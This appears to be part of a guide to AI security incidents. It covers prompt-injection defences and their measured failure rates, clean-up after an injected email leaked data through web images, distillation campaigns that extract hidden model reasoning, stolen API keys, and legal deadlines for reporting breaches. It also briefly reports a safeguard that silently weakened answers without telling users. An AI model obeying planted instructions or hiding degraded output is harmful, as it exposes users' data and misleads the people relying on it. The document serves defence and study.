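David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. The designer's job is then to limit what the model can do when this happens. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

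*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for pessimism about preventing prompt injection. It cites OpenAI's statement that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also describes a study in which Milad Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each of twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In tests on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99 per cent of the time, so some of the test scenarios evidently resisted repeated attempts. Even so, 63 per cent is far too high for an assistant that reads email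 from unknown senders.

The main response is to design systems on the assumption that the model will be fooled. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the system reads any untrusted text. It labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks those labels before a tool runs. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, it completed 77 per cent of tasks while under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and none of the injections it was built to stop succeeded. Progent, another design, checks each tool call against rules about what the task needs. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model and found a drop from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack they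 wrote specifically to get past Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time, but they tried only one such attack.

These results look worse on less predictable work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it goes, whereas all the tasks Li and colleagues wrote require this. On their tasks, CaMeL let no attacks through but completed no tasks with any of the four main models tested. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 6.7 per cent of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 53.3 per cent for an undefended agent. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can revise it, completed 30 per cent and let through 0.8 per cent of attacks. A company could reasonably accept CaMeL's limitations for paying invoices in a fixed sequence, but CaMeL would be useless as a general office assistant.

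Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gave a computer-checked proof of a more exact result for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The proof compares each agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the twin. An assistant that is supposed to send its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting therefore passes, even if an injection prompts it to send the same thing.

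Dongol showed that an agent passes if, when it first reads untrusted text, the controls revoke every tool an injection could use and never restore those tools during the task. The timing of the revocation matters because an agent that reads a hostile email and opens a private file before losing its mail tool can leak the file. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It covers only leaks, not other harm such as an agent deleting files.

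Human approval has a similar weak point. If a user approves "the next email", an injection can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact message limits the injected call to sending that message. An attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text, but this leaks much less.

The NCSC's argument is compatible with these designs, since David C also recommends fixed limits on what a system can do. The dispute is mostly about what counts as a fix. Nobody has a patch that makes a general-purpose model reliably ignore planted instructions, but a company can close a particular route for stolen data and, for some simple agents, prove that it is closed. Closing the route also makes the assistant less useful, because it can't answer customers if it loses its mail tool after reading outside mail. Dongol points out that a control blocking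 every action would pass the security test, so someone has to check separately that the assistant still does its job.

The company in the invented case can stop leaks through web images by permanently blocking them in any answer that draws on outside email. Employees lose little, because they still get the text. The company should then record prompt injection itself as a continuing risk with a named owner, rather than mark it as fixed, because the next hostile email may still manipulate the model.

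### Restoring service

Before putting the assistant back into use, the team should check that the planted text is gone from every place the assistant reads. Deleting the email from 400 mailboxes may leave copies in the search index, saved notes and forwarded messages. Searching for distinctive passages will find exact copies, but the attacker may also have sent reworded versions, so the team should look for other emails that came from the same sender or point to the same server.

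An engineer should test the block on the leak route separately, by making a test copy of the assistant produce an answer containing an externally hosted image and confirming that the browser doesn't request it. Asking the model to leak something may not test the block, because the model may refuse. The team should then run the original attack and reworded versions many times, since a few harmless results prove little. Meghnagi and colleagues also call for ordinary tasks in the test set, because a new filter or system prompt can break work that seems unrelated.

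CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at important points. The company could bring back search of internal files first, then outside email, and finally any tool that sends data out. Microsoft adds a watch period after each stage of a fix. During that period, an alert should go off if the assistant retrieves a known copy of the hostile email or if anyone's browser contacts the attacker's server, because either would mean the clean-up missed something.

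A common mistake is to block a phrase from the malicious email and close the case. The block helps in the first hour, when other copies may be arriving, but it won't stop a reworded email. Telling the model in the system prompt to ignore instructions in email isn't a permanent fix either, since the model may not follow that instruction.

Teams may also repair the assistant but forget to deal with what it leaked. If one of the five requests had contained a password from a shared file, that password would still work after the company had removed the email and blocked the images. Before the case closes, someone has to check the leaked text and replace every password, key and access token it contains.

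## Responding to model extraction and API abuse

Each request in a model extraction campaign can look like ordinary use, so detecting the copying means checking who opened the accounts, how many of them send similar requests, and whether they are coordinated. Use of a stolen API key is also hard to spot, because the thief's requests carry the owner's valid credentials.

The best-documented cases are distillation campaigns that US companies and agencies attribute to Chinese AI developers. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals.

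### The 2026 disclosures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying abilities from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mostly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning (the steps a model writes out before it answers). Earlier that month, OpenAI had warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026).

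The next accusation was against Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company. Anthropic made it in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates to 10 June. According to Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

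In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the count, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote to the senators.

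On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report covers the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

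The advisory has at least one chronological problem. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 by mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used them, but the list can't be an accurate account of what went into the original R1.

### Patterns across accounts

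The Alibaba figures in the June letter average 1,152 exchanges per account, or about 26 a day over 45 days. A programmer using a coding assistant could exceed that daily figure in a morning. The same calculation gives even lower numbers for two campaigns in the September report.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
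| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customer requests it passed to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |

These are averages over accounts that probably didn't all last the whole period. If each Alibaba account worked for only a week before Anthropic banned it, the daily figure would be about 165. Even the peak rate of 857 is modest compared with the 12,000 requests a day from a business whose 400 employees each ask 30 questions through one account. A per-account limit low enough to stop the distillers would therefore block many legitimate customers first.

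The pattern is easier to see across accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods, sent identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. It also describes a harmless request for expert data analysis that hundreds of accounts sent, with variations, tens of thousands of times. The agencies recommend watching for subscriptions that cost little relative to their use, and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds two more signs from the advisory: similar registration details and frequent switching between models.

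Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Students on the same course send similar prompts, and a software company's automated tests may run every night at the same minute. A researcher comparing models switches between them constantly and may use up a new account's allowance on the first day. A provider needs several independent signs before it treats a group of accounts as one operation, and it should record which signs it relied on, because a customer may appeal.

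Some distillation leaves nothing unusual in the text of the requests. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept copies for training. Because customers had sent these requests for real work, they looked ordinary. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through third-party services. A laboratory that buys transcripts this way may never send the provider a request, so the provider has to look for the service that resells access.

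### Preserving evidence and naming a culprit

Closing an account alerts its operator, so the provider should first copy the prompts, outputs, registration and payment records, network addresses and request times for the whole group of linked accounts. Meanwhile, it can lower the group's rate limits, which is less likely to alert the operator than a ban.

Watching a campaign for longer can produce better evidence. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But the attacker also collects more answers while the provider watches. At Alibaba's peak rate, each hour of observation would have given away about 125,000 exchanges.

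The evidence also needs protection. Some laboratories forwarded their customers' requests, so Anthropic received other people's sensitive data, including footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras and working passwords for a Russian government database. Few of those people probably knew that Anthropic had their data. A provider in this position should limit who can open the records and ask its privacy lawyers early whether it has to notify anyone.

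Attribution involves several separate claims. The provider may first establish that one operator controls a group of accounts, then that the operator works for a particular laboratory, and finally that the laboratory's managers ordered the work. Anthropic said in February that it had "high confidence" in all three of its attributions. Its general grounds were matching network addresses, request metadata (technical details sent along with each request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. For the individual laboratories it gave more detail:

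- It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata.
- Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans.

Links to named staff are strong evidence if the metadata is genuine. Timing is weaker evidence, because anyone copying coding abilities might become more active when a better coding model appears. Anthropic also had metadata and infrastructure evidence against MiniMax, though. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence it had but can't assess their quality.

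Shared account pools make misattribution more likely. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies buy from the same proxy services. An investigator who attributed a whole pool to the first customer identified would blame that company for other customers' traffic. The agencies also allege that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers this as an inference and presents no direct evidence of state direction.

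A provider can cut off fraudulent accounts without knowing who is behind them. It needs attribution to act against everything one organisation controls, to sue, or to accuse a company in public. The standard of proof should rise in that order.

### Bans and identity checks

Bans are necessary because an account that stays open keeps producing training data, but they rarely end a campaign. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those it lost. In the Alibaba case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

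Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, explains why the supply of accounts is so hard to exhaust. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so professors, students, programmers and hobbyists there buy it through a grey market. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and "transfer stations", which pass requests to the provider while hiding where they came from. Users may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Suppliers fund part of the discount by selling records of users' requests and the model's answers to Chinese model developers. Any one distiller provides only part of this market's business, so the market would survive if that distiller gave up.

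Identity checks make accounts harder to open. In February, Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. It can now also ask existing users for proof of identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Sellers use forged documents or, if those don't work, travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the check in person.

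These measures burden honest customers. A student has to hand over an identity document to use a discount, and a start-up may wait for approval while its competitor works. A ban is worse, because a business that has built a product on the model can lose access overnight. A customer whose stolen key ended up in a proxy network may lose their account for what the thief did. It makes sense to start with a lower limit where the evidence is mixed, and to have a person available who can reverse a mistake within hours.

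### Making the answers less useful

Providers can also reduce what a distiller gains from each exchange. Anthropic's main step was to restrict access to Claude's reasoning. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports the company's own test of how much that reasoning helps a copier. A model trained on full reasoning records from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent, so it was weaker but still useful.

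For newer Claude models, Anthropic stops recently created API accounts from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract hidden reasoning. Classifiers block suspected extraction attempts, and accounts with repeated attempts get tighter limits. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that these methods reduce the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

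That is a large reduction, but it covers only what Anthropic could detect on its own service. A laboratory might replace the lost data with purchased transcripts or output from another company's model. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, had already given up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a leading model from another US laboratory, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

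*Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, December 2026) relays a report by The Information that Chinese companies switched to distilling Google's newest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. According to that report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. If the report is right, some of the distillation that Anthropic blocked moved to Google.

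EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes how Anthropic's defences affect legitimate customers. Some developers had to update their software, and the classifiers wrongly block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. A product that makes 50,000 requests a day could therefore have up to 50 unexplained failures daily. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from distillers, and that it acknowledged doing nothing would have been easier because a distiller is still a paying customer.

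The agencies recommend a more controversial measure, in which providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The altered answers can have shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a different style. The provider would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators but not the account holder, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. As SecureWorld points out, the provider would have to distinguish a distiller from a large business customer or someone running a benchmark, and it could miss a distiller or alter a legitimate user's answers.

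When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, one of the model's safeguards weakened some answers without telling users. Customers objected, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the company apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff". A separate safeguard against distillation was visible from the start. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, it passed flagged requests to a weaker model and told the user.

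Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives. The company nevertheless concluded that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why.

A hidden change made to counter distillation does the most harm when the provider has flagged the wrong person. A programmer who unknowingly gets shallower reasoning may ship a fault that the full model would have caught, and a security team may spend days investigating why its assistant has got worse. The change may not stay hidden for long, since the agencies themselves report that distillers run quality checks to detect such defences. A provider that still wants to use the measure should keep the answers correct, log every change and let support staff see the log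 when a customer complains.

None of this recovers answers that a distiller has already collected. The distiller can copy them to any number of machines within minutes, and once a model has been trained on them, nobody can delete them from it as they would a file. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Containment in these cases means limiting future losses, so detecting an attack hours sooner matters more than cleaning up thoroughly. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack.

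### Sharing indicators and publishing

No provider sees a whole campaign, because one operation may spread its requests across several companies' models, the cloud platforms that also sell those models, and aggregators, which offer many models through one connection. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. Useful indicators include network addresses, payment patterns and the wording of repeated prompts.

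Companies could share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but that agreement can't oblige an aggregator outside the Forum to check its customers. Anthropic also shares indicators directly with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. The US government promised in April to share intelligence about the campaigns with AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren was unimpressed by the plan, which offered mainly information sharing, best practices and a commitment to explore penalties.

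SecureWorld notes that the agencies' proposal doesn't specify who would convene the exchange or what legal protection the companies would have. Both gaps matter because the companies are competitors. Passing each other customer records could expose personal data or commercial secrets, and competition lawyers may object. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly marks a university's network address as part of a proxy service and three others copy the entry, the university's researchers could lose access to all four. Shared indicators should carry a confidence level and an expiry date, and the receiving company should check them against its own logs before it bans anyone.

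When a provider publishes its findings, they reach companies outside any sharing agreement, and customers can learn that a supplier has been passing on their data. Distillers can also learn which signs gave them away. To limit what distillers learn, the provider can publish the number of accounts, the dates and the general grounds for attribution, and send the exact indicators privately to those who can use them. It should also state the period each figure covers. Anthropic's September report gives totals over periods ranging from 14 days to three months, so ranking the laboratories by total would be misleading.

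### Stolen keys and resold access

Proxy services also use API keys stolen from companies and individuals. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024 for running language models with stolen cloud credentials. It estimated that an undetected attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day.

A stolen key can also make its owner look like an attacker. In its September report, Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI API keys in several break-ins at business software vendors and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One member of the group had also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Developers should assume that anyone can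 read a key inside a published app, and keep it on a server.

Providers can also lose control of API keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies labelling data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. As with distillation, detection took longer than the response. The route had been open for several weeks when an outsider's tip reached Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

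Microsoft's action against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the best-known legal case. Microsoft says members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into its Azure OpenAI service, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft sued in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit disrupted the group and produced evidence, because some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, but it couldn't guarantee that people living in other countries would be tried.

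The owner of a stolen key has quicker remedies. If the thief is still using the key, the owner should revoke it at once, even though the product will stop working until a new key is in place. If the key has leaked but there is no sign of misuse in the logs, the owner can rotate it by issuing a new key, switching the software to it and then revoking the old one. The new key will be exposed too if it goes into the same public file, so the owner should find the leak first if that takes only minutes, and otherwise store the new key somewhere else.

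Spending alerts catch thieves who run up large bills but can miss those who spend little. Suppose a company spends $3,000 a month on a model and has set an alert at $4,500. At Sysdig's rate of $46,000 a day, a thief would trigger it in under two and a half hours. A thief who spends $20 a day adds only $600 in a month and never triggers it. Alerts on each key for a new country, an unfamiliar model or activity at 3 a.m. are more likely to catch the second thief. The company also needs to know whether its provider's "limit" stops requests or only sends an email, because theft at the higher rate could cost more than $100,000 over a long weekend if nobody reads the email.

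After revoking the key, the owner should ask the provider for all its records of the thief's requests, since the owner's logs won't show them. Those records may show whether the thief read stored files or attacked someone else. The owner should also tell the provider in writing that the key was stolen, and when, to support a refund claim and avoid a ban. If the records show attacks on third parties, the owner should also report the case to the police.

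An employee who uses a transfer station to save money sends the company's prompts to an unknown intermediary that may store and sell them. According to Uren, some of these sellers also charge for a leading model and secretly use a cheaper one. A security team that finds such a service on an expense claim should treat everything employees sent through it as disclosed.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

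US officials and companies tend to describe distillation as theft. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal and is common in other parts of the world. Whether a competitor may distil a model without permission could depend on how it got the outputs. The table gives a plausible reading of four cases, but courts in different countries could well decide them differently.

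| What the competitor did | Likely complaint | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for access in its own name and trained on the answers | Breach of the provider's terms | The provider sold the answers willingly |
| Opened accounts under false identities | Fraud and breach of terms | Proving who was behind the accounts |
| Used stolen keys or cards | Theft from the owners, unauthorised access | Linking the thief to the laboratory |
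| Bought transcripts from a reseller | Uncertain | The buyer may never have accepted the provider's terms |

Fraud and the use of stolen keys are wrong whatever anyone thinks of distillation, and in February Anthropic complained that its terms of service and regional restrictions had been broken. The copying itself is harder to call theft, because the provider still has its model and sells the answers to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning is more plausibly a trade secret than the answers are, since the provider takes steps to conceal it. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

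China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. Alibaba hadn't responded to the June accusation when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and calls distillation a widely used way to make models smaller. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. His point about the technique is correct, but it doesn't address the false identities.

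Critics in the West object instead that US AI companies are being inconsistent. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that these companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That history makes it awkward for Anthropic to object when others train on its output without permission. The inconsistency doesn't excuse using a stolen credit card, but it weakens the broader claim that a rival needs consent to learn from someone's text.

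There is also little public evidence of how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In a February post that also argued for restricting chip exports, Anthropic wrote that the laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes notes that neither disclosure quantifies distillation's role in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of distillation's contribution, because a developer may discard most of what it collects and a small set of well-chosen examples can improve a model considerably.

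Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese models. This evidence doesn't depend on the accusers and supports the claim that the practice is widespread, but it can't establish how good the Chinese models would have been without that output.

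Comparing companies might help show the effect of distillation, but can't isolate it. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Even if that account is right, ByteDance also differs from the accused laboratories in money, staff and data. A better test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, but only the accused laboratories have the data to do that with their own models.

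## Who must be told, and how soon

A company that discovers a leak, a stolen key or a campaign to copy its model may have to report it to a regulator, a business customer or the people whose data got out. The legal deadlines range from a few hours to 30 days and start at different moments, so a response team should record when it first suspected a breach, when it became sure and when it classified the incident. Which laws apply depends mostly on what leaked, where the affected people live and what business the company is in, and much less on the method of attack.

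### When the GDPR clock starts

If an assistant leaks personal data about customers in Europe, the first law to check is the GDPR. It distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data for them. A deployer is normally the controller of its own customers' data, and the company that runs the assistant for it is normally a processor. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and must give reasons for any delay beyond that.

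The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets this rule in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Under the guidelines, unauthorised disclosure of personal data is a breach even when the cause is inside the organisation. It therefore counts as a breach whether a planted email directed the assistant, an employee pasted a customer list into the wrong chatbot or an agent acted without instructions.

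A controller is "aware" once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. Before that, it may investigate briefly without starting the 72-hour period, but the investigation must begin as soon as possible. Clear evidence starts the period immediately. The EDPB gives the example of a third party who accidentally receives another customer's data and sends proof. In the tabletop exercise, a customer forwarded somebody else's invoice at 17:40 on a Friday, so the notice would be due at about 17:40 on Monday. EU rules on counting time limits may allow longer over a weekend, but it's safer to plan for Monday.

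News of a flaw is weaker evidence of a breach. A Copilot customer who read about ReLeak on 3 December learned that a leak had been possible, but not whether one had happened. The customer still had good reason to search its logs that week, because the EDPB expects companies to promptly investigate a possible breach, whether the tip comes from an individual, the media or their own systems.

A company can't extend the notification deadline by failing to investigate. If it doesn't act promptly on an alert and a breach later comes to light, the authority may treat the delay as a failure to notify. This could happen to the help desk that recorded a strange message as a hallucination on Monday and heard from security on Thursday. A deployer without prompt logs is also in a weak position, because the GDPR requires measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. Fines for failing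 to notify can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can penalise poor security separately.

The first notice should give the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records where possible, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken. The controller can send any missing details later, in phases. This suits a prompt-injection leak, where the team may know about three affected sessions on the first day and need a week to examine the others.

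The controller must also tell the affected individuals, as soon as reasonably feasible, if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them. A leaked password or medical record could easily meet that test. A name and an order total might not, though an attacker could use them to write a convincing fake invoice. The company should record its reasoning either way, since the GDPR requires it to document every breach and the authority may ask to see the documentation.

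Processors have a simpler duty, with no fixed number of hours. They must tell the controller "without undue delay" and need not first assess the risk to individuals. If one flaw exposes the data of 50 business customers, the processor has to report to all 50. In principle, the EDPB treats each controller as aware once its processor has informed it, so a deployer that hears late still has its 72 hours, although the people whose data was exposed have waited longer. A contract can shorten that wait. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, recommends putting AI incident response into vendor agreements. He also advises companies to add AI incidents to their existing response plan, because the same event may involve security, privacy and intellectual property.

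Companies outside the EU may have to send more notices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Version 2 of Guidelines on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, a controller with no establishment in the EU must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one member state.

### Other deadlines in December 2026

The table lists the main rules for companies that deploy or provide AI systems in the EU and in the two US states with the best-known frontier AI laws. Banks, hospitals, listed companies and government contractors may have further duties.

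| Law | Who reports what | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller: personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness |
| NIS2 | Covered organisations in listed sectors: significant incident | National response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours and notification in 72, both from awareness; final report a month after the notification |
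| DORA | Financial firms: major technology incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classifying it as major, and normally within 24 of awareness; further reports follow |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer: actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product's security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours and notification in 72, both from awareness; final report later |
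| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider: serious incident | Market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Provider: serious incident | European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| CIRCIA (US) | Covered critical infrastructure: qualifying cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for payments; not in force |
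| California breach law | Business: breach of listed types of unencrypted personal information | Affected residents; attorney general if more than 500 | 30 days from discovery; attorney general within 15 days of telling residents |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer: critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

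NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and member states apply it through their own laws. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. A leak of a few emails would often not qualify. Under the detailed EU rules for cloud providers and some other digital services, an incident that exposes the provider's trade secrets is also significant. A model provider that runs a covered cloud service might therefore have to consider whether a campaign to extract hidden reasoning qualifies, even if no personal data leaked.

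The four-hour reporting deadline under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, starts when the firm classifies the incident as major. A bank might find a prompt injection hard to classify. One test for a major incident involves malicious, unauthorised access to the bank's systems, but an AI assistant that follows instructions planted in an email uses access the bank gave it. The supervisor may well focus on the attacker's lack of authority instead, so the bank should ask its lawyers before deciding that the test isn't met.

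The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover manufacturers of software and connected devices, and extend to cloud services that a product needs to work. An assistant that people use only through a website may fall outside the act. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration on a test account wouldn't trigger the duty to report.

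One of the two measures called the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the 15-day reporting duty applies to few systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights.

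The other Digital Omnibus, which is still a proposal, would change the GDPR and incident reporting. The European Commission's version of November 2025 would require controllers to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches and give them 96 hours to do so. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that this position also includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must notify, and that no obligation has changed yet.

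The Commission also wanted one EU-level entry point for incident reports, so that companies would not have to send similar forms to several bodies. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council prefers an entry point in each country. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council would keep an EU-level information point, and that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, a company should keep a separate contact for each authority.

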